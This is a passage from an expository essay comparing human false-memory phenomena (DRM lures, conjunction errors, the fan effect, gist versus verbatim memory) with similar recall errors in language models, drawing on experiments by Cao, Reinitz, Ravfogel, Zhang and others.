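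A delay also means something different for a model. The five sums in Cao's delayed condition added a little text between the list and the test, but the list remained available to the model. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, the models' accuracy did not fall significantly over more than a hundred questions.

Yes-or-no answers may hide a weaker effect in the larger models. For another of their experiments, Cao and colleagues calculated a score from a model's probabilities for its two possible answers about a test item *q*:

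a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

Suppose a model gives "old" a probability of 0.1% for *sky* and 5% for *sleep*. It will normally answer "new" to both, but the log-odds of "old" are −6.9 for *sky* and −2.9 for *sleep*. Measuring the log-odds for lures would show whether models that reject every lure still give "old" a higher probability for related words than for unrelated ones.

### Lists that the models may already know

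Both studies used lists from published experiments. The *sleep* list appears in research papers, often under the word *sleep* and close to an explanation of the illusion. It is probably in the models' training data, which could affect the results in either direction.

A model that recognises the procedure might reject *sleep* because its training text identifies the word as the lure. Cao's prompt makes the procedure easy to recognise, since it tells the model that it is a participant in a memory experiment and asks it to choose between "remember" and "know". A model might also accept *sleep* because its training text describes people doing so. Pages that print the lure above its list may also have strengthened the association between them, in which case some of the model's errors would come from training on text about the DRM experiment. Human experiments have a similar problem with students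 who have taken a psychology course, although participants who have been told about the lures still accept many of them.

Researchers can easily check whether a model is answering from prior knowledge of the experiment by putting *sleep* on the list in half of the runs. If the model often calls *sleep* new in those runs but recognises the other fourteen or fifteen words, it is probably relying on that knowledge.

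New lists would be a more thorough check. An experimenter could choose a lure that the published lists do not use, such as *library*, and ask people which words bring it to mind. People and models would study the same new lists. If a model accepted more of the new lures than the published ones, knowledge of the trick had probably reduced its errors on the published lists. If it accepted fewer, exposure to the published lists had probably increased them. The experimenter would need to match the old and new lists for association and gist strength, because both affect how misleading a list is.

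A model could still read new lists in its context window, so it would not have to remember them. To test what it retains, researchers could train it on documents that each name a session and its fifteen words. They would then ask, in a new conversation without the documents, whether *sleep* was on the list for session 14. The model already knows the word *sleep*, so it would have to judge whether it had seen the word in that particular list. Khalifa's and Huang's experiments suggest that it would need many varied copies of each document to learn the connection between a word and its list at all.

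This experiment may produce more false memories. Training would make *bed*, *doze* and *slumber* more probable after "session 14", and because the network represents related words similarly, it would probably make *sleep* more probable too. The model's errors would resemble people's if it accepted lures nearly as often as studied words but rejected unrelated words and the lures of lists from other sessions. Testing copies of the model saved during training would also show whether it stopped accepting lures as it learned the studied words better.

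### How human the errors are

GPT-4.1 and the smaller Gemma and Llama models make the DRM error, though the evidence for GPT-4.1 is weak. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the larger models make it rarely or never. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but larger models tend to make the error less often, so there is little reason to expect more errors from newer models while the list is still in the context window.

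It is unclear whether the error depends on the same conditions in models as in people. The average rates do not show whether models accept more lures from the lists that mislead people most. Researchers could check this list by list with the norms of Chang and colleagues, at least for a model that makes enough errors. The comparison should include gist strength, the better predictor of false recognition in people.

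In a model, partial matches may play the role that activation plays in people, but monitoring works differently. A person rejects *sleep* because expected details are missing from memory, while a model can check the list itself if it is in the context. This difference limits what these experiments can reveal about remedies for models' errors. People cannot go back to a list they have only heard, so they need ways of judging a memory without it. A model would need such methods only for lists it had learned in training.

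## Details of two memories combined into one

In the DRM experiment, people falsely remember a word that was not on the list, but other false memories combine real parts in the wrong way. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gives the example of Paul, who met a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and later called one of them "Mr. Rosecrest". Psychologists call this a conjunction error. Paul had kept the parts of both names but not the record of which parts belonged together, which is known as binding.

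People can mix up two memories in several ways. Suppose a man had dinner with Anna on Tuesday at six and with Ben on Thursday at eight, and someone asks him when he had dinner with Anna.

- Blend: he says seven o'clock, a value between the two that fits neither dinner.
- Swapped detail: he says Tuesday at eight, combining the day of one dinner with the time of the other.
- Wrong memory: he says Thursday at eight, because he is remembering the dinner with Ben.

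If the question is only about the time, the answer "eight" could be a swapped detail or the wrong memory. To tell which, one has to ask about the day as well. Reinitz and his co-authors note that experimenters find swapped details easy to produce but true blends notoriously hard.

### New words and faces made from old parts

In the first experiment, 48 students spent about 20 minutes learning 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After a 15-minute task with letters on a screen, they circled the words they recognised on a list of 18. Six were studied words, six combined syllables from two different studied words, and six combined a studied syllable with a new one. The researchers ran similar experiments with line drawings of faces, where the combined faces had the hair and mouth of one studied face and the eyes and nose of another. The table shows how often the students identified each kind of item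 as one they had studied.

| Experiment | Studied | Recombined | Half new | All new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 93% | 33% | about 10% | – |
| Nonsense words, with a warning | 84% | 19% | about 6% | – |
| Faces | 87% | 46% | 23% | – |
| Faces, with extra half-new faces | 82% | 57% | 20% | – |
| Faces, with all-new faces | 71% | 52% | 19% | 13% |

The students accepted recombined items two to three times as often as half-new ones. They were also fairly sure of their mistakes, with an average confidence in the first face experiment of 3.59 on a five-point scale for falsely recognised combinations, compared with 4.31 for faces they had studied. Other students rated the recombined and half-new faces as about equally similar to the originals, so a closer resemblance does not explain why recombined faces were accepted more often.

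Students were warned that some words combined syllables from different studied words, and were told to circle only exact matches. With this warning, they circled fewer words of every kind. Their sensitivity (d') in telling studied words from recombined ones was 1.92 without the warning and 1.87 with it, so the warning made them more cautious but no better at recognising the combinations.

Reinitz and colleagues argue against the simple explanation that these errors come from familiarity. On that explanation, a recombined face feels more familiar than a half-new one because it has two old parts instead of one. If each old part added the same amount of familiarity, each should raise the z value of the acceptance rate equally. In the last experiment, the first old part raised it by 0.25 and the second by 0.93. The students seem to have made many errors only when both parts were old.

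The researchers also found conjunction errors in recall, where students see no test item that could feel familiar. Twenty-four students learned 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and then wrote down as many as they could. They combined nouns from different sentences 19 times, but combined a studied noun with a new one only three times. This difference is weaker evidence of combined memories than it looks, because a student who remembered the lawyer and guessed the rest would probably choose another noun from the list, since those nouns were fresh in mind.

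Familiarity probably plays some part in these errors. In *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures*, people who had to answer quickly recognised fewer studied words but made more conjunction errors. The paper favours a dual-process account, in which people judge an item by both its familiarity and their recollection of what they studied. Recollection takes longer, so someone in a hurry has to judge "Rosecrest" by its familiar syllables alone. With enough time, they may remember "Rosemond" and reject "Rosecrest".

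### The fan effect

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson found that people take longer to recognise a fact when its parts appear in more of the facts they have studied. This is called the fan effect, and an item's fan is the number of studied facts that contain it. If a list contains "The doctor is in the park", "The doctor is in the bank" and "The lawyer is in the park", the doctor and the park each have a fan of 2, while the bank and the lawyer each have a fan of 1.

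Fan experiments also test for conjunction errors, because the new items usually recombine studied pairs. A participant asked "Is the lawyer in the bank?" has studied both "lawyer" and "bank", so they can reject the pairing only by knowing which person went with which place.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani included two such experiments in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. In the first, which used lists of 32 people and places, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% at fan 1 to 91.5% at fan 2. The second mixed fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20 in one list of 980 pairs. It used made-up names for objects and locations so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in training. They asked about all 980 pairs and 980 recombined ones, and repeated the experiment five times with new names.

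The table compares the results with two human experiments that Cao and his co-authors cite, one by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross (1983) and one by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett (1977).

| Participants | Fan | Hits | False alarms to recombined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| People (Reder and Ross) | 1 | no consistent decline with fan | 9% |
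| People (Reder and Ross) | 4 | no consistent decline with fan | 22% |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett) | 1 | 98% | 3% |
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett) | 2 | 90% | 7% |

False alarms rose with fan in all three experiments. GPT-4.1's hits stayed near the ceiling, which resembles Reder and Ross's results more than Wickelgren and Corbett's. For GPT-4.1, the rates at the two ends give:

Fan 1: d' = z(0.970) − z(0.169) = 1.88 + 0.96 = 2.84

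Fan 20: d' = z(0.988) − z(0.525) = 2.26 − 0.06 = 2.19 (rounded down from unrounded values)

The model was therefore worse at telling studied pairs from recombined ones at fan 20, but d' did not fall steadily as fan increased. Results at fan 1 and fan 2 differed little, and false alarms began to rise at fan 3. The small increase in hits offset over a third of the loss in d' that the extra false alarms would have caused.

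The results at the highest fans may be less reliable, because twenty objects and twenty locations can form only 400 different pairs, and the list at fan 20 contained 400 pairs. If these were all different, no new combinations were left for the test. So either some pairs occurred more than once, or the recombined pairs used names from elsewhere, or participants had already studied some of the pairs scored as new. The last possibility would inflate the false-alarm rate. Fans of 7 and below don't have this problem.

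### Summed familiarity or weaker memories

Psychologists have two main explanations for the fan effect, and they make different predictions about studied pairs. In ACT-R, a theory of memory that Anderson developed, an item such as "doctor" sends activation to every fact that contains it. The more facts there are, the less each one receives:

strength of the link from an item to a fact = S − ln(fan)

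Here S is the maximum strength. Raising the fan from 1 to 20 lowers the strength of each link by ln(20), or about 3.0, so studied facts should become harder to recognise.

In global-matching models, a person compares the test item with everything they have studied and adds up the matches. Suppose each shared word counts as one point. If a recombined pair's object and location each appear in one studied fact (fan 1), the pair gets 2 points. If each appears in 20 facts (fan 20), the pair gets 40 points, even though the person never studied it. A false combination therefore becomes more familiar as its parts occur in more of the studied facts.

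GPT-4.1's answers fit the second explanation better. Cao and colleagues measured the log-odds of "old" for each pair. Between fan 1 and fan 20, the average for recombined pairs rose from about −4.7 to 0, the point at which "old" and "new" are equally probable. The average for studied pairs also rose, from 6.6 to 8.3, so the high fan had not made the model lose the studied facts. Weaker links should have lowered this average.

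However, a simple sum does not fully explain the results, because it would give studied and recombined pairs the same number of extra points, and the recombined pairs gained almost three times as much. Cao and his co-authors plan to fit both kinds of model to the full data and do not claim to have identified the mechanism. Fan also determines how many times an item appears in the text. An experimenter could separate the two by repeating one pair 20 times and comparing it with an item that has 20 different partners.

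False alarms also rose during the test, from 12.7% among the first 280 questions to 64.9% among the last. By then the model had seen each name in many earlier questions, which may have made the recombined pairs more familiar. The longer text may also have made the exact pair harder to find. This rise does not explain the effect of fan, since the questions about different fans came in random order.

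### Other binding errors in the context window

GPT-4.1 had the list in its context window, as in the DRM experiment, but made many more errors here. Matching a single word is easier than checking whether two words belong together, especially in a list of 980 pairs with many shared parts.

A similar problem arises when a model has to connect an item with its position. In the n-back task, the model reads a series of letters and judges whether the latest one matches the letter N places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 models, the largest with 14 billion weights. When N was 2, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched the one either one or three places back, but only 4% of other wrong letters. It had information about which letters were recent but confused their positions. The paper then examines whether the model looked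 at the wrong letter or misread the right one. The first error roughly corresponds to choosing the wrong memory, and the second to swapping a detail.

In spoken conversations, a model may have to connect a statement with a voice. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that accept audio. In one example, two users talk about replacing a lamp in separate conversations, and one user later asks about their own earlier remarks. The model must use the voice to choose the right conversation. The models remembered what people said much better than who said it. This could be a failure of binding, but the models may instead have failed to tell the voices apart.

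The design of the network also matters. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) found that in hybrid models, a compressed running state kept the parts of items but not the information about which parts belonged together, while the component that works like a transformer's memory rejected false combinations.

### Facts stored as sums

Fan may also matter for facts stored in the weights. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found that fan affected models' certainty in a similar way whether it came from the prompt or from the training data. They measured the probability of the models' answers, which does not show how the network stores the facts.

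*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of storage that would lead to conjunction errors. A network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. In this account, a person's embedding is a sum of that person's attributes, such as birthplace and workplace, and another part of the network selects the attribute needed to answer the question.

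Suppose the network has to learn that Mira was born in Oslo and works in Lima. It represents Oslo as (1, 0) and Lima as (0, 1).

1. With four numbers for each person, the network can use the first two for the birthplace and the last two for the workplace. Mira's embedding is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1).
2. When the question is about her birthplace, the selector reads the first two numbers, (1, 0), and the answer is Oslo. When it is about her workplace, the selector reads (0, 1), and the answer is Lima.
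3. With only two numbers for each person, both attributes must share the same space. Mira's embedding becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).
4. The selector can no longer separate them. Oslo and Lima fit equally well whichever question it receives. Someone born in Lima who works in Oslo would have the same embedding as Mira.

The network still stores both of Mira's cities but no longer stores which was which. In a less extreme case, the attributes overlap only partly, and the network usually gives the right answer by a small margin.

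To test this account, Ravfogel and his co-authors trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 16 relations each. They gave it fewer numbers per embedding than it needed and sorted its errors into three groups: the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, an attribute of a similar subject, and an attribute close to the correct one. For comparison, they trained networks whose embeddings stayed at random starting values, so these networks had to store the facts in other weights.

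| Embeddings | Numbers per embedding | Accuracy | Errors with right subject, wrong relation | Errors from similar subject | Errors close to correct attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Random | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

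With learned embeddings of these sizes, 84 to 89% of errors belonged to one of the three groups. Most had the right subject and the wrong relation, which would be true of only 0.37% of errors if the network chose wrong answers at random. With embeddings of 48 numbers, the network gave on average 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's other attributes. Its internal state was thus a mixture, but it still answered with a single attribute, so the error was a swapped detail, like those in the students' false sentences, rather than a blend.

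Networks with random embeddings made fewer errors of this kind at similar accuracy, so these errors depend on how the network stores facts, not only on having too little room for them.

The researchers have not tested whether pretrained language models make these errors for the same reason. They found that a simple linear calculation could often recover facts about a subject from the models' internal states. On facts that three models already knew, the calculation gave the correct answer 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. This supports the idea that models store attributes in a form that is easy to read out, but it does not explain their errors.

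The random facts in the experiment also differ from real ones because any of the 4,096 attributes could answer any question. A language model asked for someone's birthplace is unlikely to reply "physicist", so it would mainly confuse relations with the same kind of answer, such as birthplace and place of death. Giving a country's largest city as its capital would resemble the experiment's errors more closely than confusing one capital city with another, which is the comparison Ravfogel and his co-authors suggest. A model that gives Madrid as the capital of France confuses two countries, and errors involving similar subjects or attributes were rare in the experiment.

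### Common facts that displace rarer ones

The random facts were all equally frequent, but in ordinary training text some facts appear far more often than others. A common fact can displace a rarer one that shares some of its words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called this effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), which studies the network components involved, describes the two facts as competing for the same background knowledge.

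*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive. But when a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer for the famous thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

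To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements. Each common statement shared some words with a rarer one, much as "Happy New Year" shares a word with "Happy Groundhog Day". An overshadowed model would complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers calculated:

R = rate of the common answer to the rare prompt / rate of the common answer to its own prompt

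R rose in proportion to the logarithm of how much more frequent the common statement was. Going from twice as frequent to ten times as frequent therefore added about as much to R as going from ten times to fifty. R also rose when the shared words made up more of the prompt, as in the example of the cat. The training text contained no false statements, so these errors came from the way the models learned and used true ones.

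Overshadowing depends on relative frequency, so it can affect facts that are not especially rare. It could be one reason the models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall many rare facts they had encoded, but the researchers did not check whether a more common fact had replaced the right one.

R also increased with model size across models with 160 million to 13 billion weights. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that larger models compress information more and so merge rarer patterns into common ones. It is unclear whether this holds for today's much larger models, whose training text the researchers could not examine. Larger models generally answer more factual questions correctly, so overshadowing would have to account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

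The answer "Kaplan" does not show whether the model swapped a detail or recalled the wrong paper. Asking the model for the paper's date would help. If it gives the date of Kaplan's paper, it has probably confused the two papers. If it gives the correct date with the wrong author, it has combined details from both.

The researchers also developed a way to reduce overshadowing without further training. It compares the probability of each possible answer with and without the overshadowed word:

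score = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question without the word)

Suppose a model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.40 when the question includes "singer" and 0.60 when it does not. It gives a real singer's name 0.20 with the word and 0.02 without it. The scores are log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 and log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30, so the singer now ranks first. On one of the researchers' tests, this scoring raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model must therefore have had some information about the rarer answers that it was not using.

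### Comparing the errors

Both people and GPT-4.1 accept false combinations of studied parts. GPT-4.1 makes this error much more often than the DRM error. However, the GPT-4.1 experiment lacked the half-new items that Reinitz and colleagues used. Adding them would show whether the model accepts a pair because both parts are old or whether one old part is enough.

People and models also make these errors under some of the same conditions. A higher fan increases false alarms in both, although people studied far shorter lists and could not reread them. These experiments did not include an equivalent, for models, of hurrying people. One could compare a model's answers when it must respond at once with its answers after it has searched the list.

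The evidence about mechanisms is mixed. GPT-4.1's results favour summed familiarity, which Reinitz and his co-authors consider insufficient to explain human conjunction errors. But on the dual-process account, familiarity produces these errors in people and recollection prevents them, so the model may share the familiarity process but make poor use of recollection. For facts stored in the weights, the sum of attributes resembles the human memory that Reinitz and his co-authors propose, which is made of separately stored parts. So far, researchers have linked this form of storage to conjunction errors only in small networks trained on artificial facts.

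The remedies for people and models have less in common. Telling people about false combinations made them more cautious but not more accurate. In a small network, increasing the embeddings from 48 to 64 numbers raised accuracy from 59% to 99%, and the scoring method of Zhang and colleagues changes how a program chooses among a model's answers, but neither remedy can be used on people. When the facts are in the context window, a program can also search it for the exact pair of details.

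## Remembering the gist and filling in the details

Paul, who called someone "Mr. Rosecrest", had remembered the parts of two names but not how they fitted together. People also do the reverse, remembering the gist of an experience but forgetting many of its details. When they describe it later, they fill the gaps with details that fit the gist.

### Bartlett's ghost story

Frederic Bartlett studied this with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that the anthropologist Franz Boas had published in 1901. Warriors in a canoe ask two young men to join a raid, and one of them goes. During the fight he hears that he has been shot, but he feels no pain and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells people what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

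Bartlett chose the tale because its culture and style were foreign to his Cambridge students and its events seemed loosely connected. In repeated reproduction, the same person wrote the story from memory several times, at increasing intervals. In serial reproduction, each person read the previous person's version and then reproduced it from memory.

According to Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, Bartlett found that the story became shorter, its style and rhythm rarely survived, its details quickly became stereotyped, and its events changed into more familiar ones. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces a version that one participant wrote after 20 hours. In the original, one young man won't go because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is, but in the participant's version he refuses "on the ground of family ties". The participant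 also changed the canoe to a boat and made the ghosts the enemy. Schwartz, in *Remembering Bartlett*, mentions participants who changed the paddling to rowing and the black thing to foam at the mouth.

The participant whose version DePaul reproduces kept the black thing, although it is the strangest detail in the story. This is consistent with Bartlett's view that a group makes foreign material conventional by dropping or reworking whatever doesn't fit, but also keeps a few odd details, sometimes ones that clearly mark the material as foreign.

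Bartlett explained the changes by proposing that people remember with the help of schemas, or organised bodies of past experience. He had seen something similar in earlier experiments on perception. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes how he showed people designs for a fraction of a second and asked what they had seen. Several people called one design an anchor and drew the ring at the top larger than it was. Another person called it a pick-axe and drew it with pointed prongs.

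Bartlett's experiments were loose by modern standards. Several attempts failed to replicate his finding that the same person's errors increase over time. Bergman and Roediger then followed his procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and their results broadly agreed with his. Bartlett did not think that memory is always unreliable. Some stories change more than others, and people pass on a well-known urban legend more accurately than "The War of the Ghosts", as we would expect if they rely on schemas. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) describes later research in which the overall course of a story stayed much the same across people's retellings, but details dropped out.

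### Gist traces and verbatim traces

The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which explains such errors with two kinds of memory trace. Someone who hears *bed*, *snore* and *doze* stores verbatim traces of the words, including how they sounded, and in parallel a gist trace of what they mean together, such as "words about sleeping". Verbatim traces fade sooner than gist traces.

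If someone later asks her whether *sleep* was on the list, the gist trace favours "yes". She can still reject the word if a verbatim trace shows her that what she heard was different. In a simplified form:

probability of accepting *sleep* = g × (1 − v)

Here g is the probability that she uses the gist trace, and v is the probability that a verbatim trace leads her to reject the word. Suppose that shortly after the list, g is 0.8 and v is 0.5, so she accepts *sleep* with probability 0.40. Three weeks later, g has fallen to 0.6 and v to 0.1, so the probability has risen to 0.54. She makes more false recognitions even though she remembers less.

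Experiments with long delays show that false memories outlast true ones. *Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020) cites one in which people's recall of list words fell sharply over three weeks, while their recall of critical lures hardly changed. In another experiment, false recall had also almost disappeared after two months, so the gist fades too.

### Forgetting as compression

Nagy and his co-authors explain gist-based errors by treating memory as lossy compression, rather than by proposing separate traces. Lossy compression makes a file, such as a photograph, smaller by discarding some of its information. On their account, a person's semantic memory contains a model of what the world is usually like. The person stores an experience as the values of a few general features of that model, such as the theme of a word list, and at recall uses the model to generate likely values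 for everything else.

The best way to compress an experience minimises:

cost = D + βR

D is the expected error in the reconstruction, R is the amount of information stored, and β is the weight given to limiting storage. When β is low, the person can keep a nearly exact record. As β rises, the record becomes more general, until it contains nothing about the particular event and the person describes a typical one.

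Suppose a woman stays in 100 hotel rooms. The bed is to the left of the door in 50 rooms and to the right in the other 50. The towels are white in 90 rooms and blue in 10. She can remember 100 bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

- If she records the position of every bed, she uses all 100 bits. She has nothing left for the towels, so she always answers "white". She gets every bed right and ten towels wrong.
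- If she records the colour of every towel, an efficient code needs only about 47 bits, because most towels are white. The remaining 53 bits cover the beds in 53 rooms. She guesses the other 47 and gets about 23 or 24 wrong.

She makes fewer errors if she stores the detail she could not have predicted and fills in the predictable one. All ten errors are then plausible. She remembers white towels in rooms where they were blue, and never the reverse. The example treats both details as equally important, but in Nagy and colleagues' account, a person's model of the world also determines which details matter.

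The researchers tested their account with neural networks that compress an input into a small code and then reconstruct it. They trained one on chess positions. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, amateurs can place about five pieces correctly from memory, and grandmasters nearly all of them. Grandmasters lose most of this advantage if the pieces have been shuffled. Similarly, the network became more accurate on real positions as it trained on more games, but improved much less on shuffled ones.

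A second network, trained on Wikipedia, reconstructed DRM lists and produced critical lures about as often as the real words. As compression increased, it recovered fewer real words, while lures at first became more common and then also disappeared, much as happens in people's memory over several weeks. A third network redrew a sketch that could be either a pair of glasses or a dumbbell. Like people, it changed the drawing to suit the label it received.

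The match with human forgetting is weaker than it appears. Nagy and his co-authors trained a separate network for each level of compression, so their results don't show that a single memory trace could pass from one level to the next. They also had to choose which level corresponds to which delay.

The two theories agree on most of these errors but describe storage differently. In fuzzy-trace theory, a person has a gist trace and verbatim traces at the same time, and can lose one and keep the other. In the compression account, gist and verbatim memory are the two ends of a continuum. Researchers cannot remove one kind of trace from a person's brain to see what the other does alone, but they can do something close to this in some language models.

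### A model with two stores

A standard transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context window. Hybrid models combine this record with a second store that works differently. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tested what each store contributes, mainly in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which have about four and three billion weights.

The first store is the KV (key-value) cache. For every token, it holds one set of numbers that the model uses to find the token again and another that contains the information to retrieve, so the cache grows with the text. The second store is the recurrent state, which the model updates after each token. Its size is fixed, so it has to hold a page in the same space as a sentence.

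To separate the two, the researchers had a model read a text and saved both the cache and the recurrent state. They then gave it a question with both stores in place, with only the cache, or with only the recurrent state. The store they removed was empty when the model began to read the question. They also had to check that the saved state reached the model, because common software ignores it without warning when the question arrives in one piece, which makes the state seem to contain nothing. This happened with one model until they fed it the question token by token.

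Qwen3.5-4B needed the cache to look things up. When the text was a small dictionary and the question asked for one entry, the model answered correctly every time with both stores, 89% of the time with only the cache, and never with only the recurrent state. It needed the state to follow instructions about how to answer. After a text such as "Answer only in French", it replied to English questions in the right language 97% of the time with both stores, 70% with only the state, and 1% with only the cache. The cache still held the information, since a larger Qwen model with only the cache could name the requested language 90% of the time, though it almost never answered in it.

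The researchers then ran a DRM test with lists of eight to ten words and asked the models whether an exact word had been on the list. The table shows how often they answered "yes".

| Model | Store | Related absent words | Unrelated absent words | Words on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Both | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | State only | 87% | 10% | 98% |
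| Qwen3.5-9B | State only | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | State only | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Cache only | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | State only | 99% | 18% | 99% |

Qwen3.5-4B accepted most related words and few unrelated ones when it had only the recurrent state, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains little of the error. Its d' for telling list words from related words that weren't on the list was 0.93. Qwen3.5-9B had a d' of 0.25, close to the 0.16 of the 530 students who heard such lists. No other model in the DRM experiments described so far matches the human pattern as closely.

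Falcon-H1-7B is an exception. With only the cache, it accepted more than half of the unrelated words, so it seems biased towards answering "yes" when a store is missing. This makes its 99% acceptance rate for related words harder to interpret, although it still accepted them far more often than unrelated words.

The second memory test measured conjunction errors. A list might contain *sunflower* and *moonlight*, and the model had to say whether *sunlight* had been on it. With both stores, Qwen3.5-4B never made this error. With only the state, it accepted 32% of such words. It accepted 18% when only the first part had been on the list, 5% when only the second part had, and 10% when neither had. The paper describes the rates for a single part as near the floor, but 18% is too high for that description. Still, the two parts together raised acceptance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

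The state is a poor record in this test, even by human standards. Using it, the model recognised only 53% of the words on the list, with a d' of 0.54 for telling them from recombined ones. The students who learned nonsense words had a d' of 1.92, though on different material and after much more study. Some of the errors may also be DRM errors, because *sunlight* is related in meaning to both *sunflower* and *moonlight*.

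The conjunction effect does not appear in every model. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words, but also 68% of words with neither part on the list. Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers ran only once, accepted 52% of recombined words, compared with 50% and 52% in the two conditions with only one part on the list.

The researchers say that their results show what each store does for the answer, not everything it contains. They also acknowledge that emptying one store creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could cause some of the failures. To deal with this, they combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so neither store was empty. In the two main models, at least 99% of answers took the dictionary entry from the first text and the language from the second.

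They did not repeat the memory tests in this way. One could pair the state from a list about sleep with the cache from a list about fruit, and ask about *sleep*. If the model answered "yes" more often than it did after reading only about fruit, that would show that the state produces false recognition even in a model with two full stores.

Fuzzy-trace theory fits these results quite well. The recurrent state supports false recognition, and the cache supplies the exact record that prevents it. However, the state also controls the language and persona in which a model answers, which psychologists don't consider part of a gist trace. The paper itself compares the stores to explicit memory, which a person can report, and implicit memory, which affects their behaviour without being reported.

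Older models show a similar contrast. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, used short texts in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, has a coffee and reads the list again. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives the next word a low probability. In GPT-2, a transformer, surprisal on the repeated nouns fell to 2% of its value on the first list, but only to 58% when the nouns came back in a different order. In an LSTM, an earlier kind of network with only a recurrent state, it fell only to about 95%, and only when the nouns in both lists belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference, so the LSTM had kept little more than the topic of the list.

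### Exact wording in the weights

A model's weights also have a fixed size, and the model is trained on far more text than they could store word for word. This is a reason to expect parametric memory to work like a gist trace, but models can also recite long passages exactly.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) investigated when this happens. They continued training Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and added passages that could not have appeared in the original training data. After a passage appeared once, among 128 examples processed together, the largest model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it. Pythia's original training processed 1,024 examples together, so a single appearance would have had even less effect.

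Models sometimes recite text that seems to have appeared only rarely in training. Huang and her co-authors examined such cases and found that most did not show that the model had memorised rare text. Over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others had appeared more often in slightly different versions. Still others followed a pattern, such as a series of numbers, so the model could continue them without memorising them.

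The models therefore needed repetition, as most people do when they learn a poem. Memorisation also depended on how well a passage fitted the model's general knowledge. Models usually memorised ordinary passages better than the same passages with their tokens shuffled, just as chess grandmasters remember real positions better than random ones. The compression account explains both findings, because a person or model that can predict part of the material has less to store.

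There is more direct evidence that models rely on prediction when they recite. Huang and her co-authors compared each model with a control that had the same training without the inserted passages. The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the model trained on the passages had memorised. Many tokens also did not depend on the words that had started the recitation. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one. They suggest that a model may store only some of the tokens and "fill in the gaps" with its general ability to predict text.

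Bartlett's students also filled gaps, but they got many details wrong, while these models produced the exact words. If the compression account is right, errors should occur where a passage departs from what is usual. A model that had partly memorised a passage should tend to replace rare words with common ones, and seldom do the reverse. Researchers could look for this pattern in passages that a model recites almost perfectly.

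Researchers could also test which kind of memory fades first. In the experiment where passages appeared only once, the models' exact recall was best 25 to 100 training steps after the passage and then declined. The experiment did not measure whether memory of the gist lasted longer, as fuzzy-trace theory would predict. The models were also small by current standards. Larger models memorise more, so the finding about single appearances may not hold for them.

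### Typical answers to factual questions

In some of the factual errors described earlier, a typical detail seems to have replaced the particular one, as when a model calls a nurse "she" or credits a paper on scaling laws to the author of a better-known one. One could predict either answer from the subject alone. But a model that had never stored the fact would give the same answer, so single examples cannot show that a model kept the gist and lost the detail.

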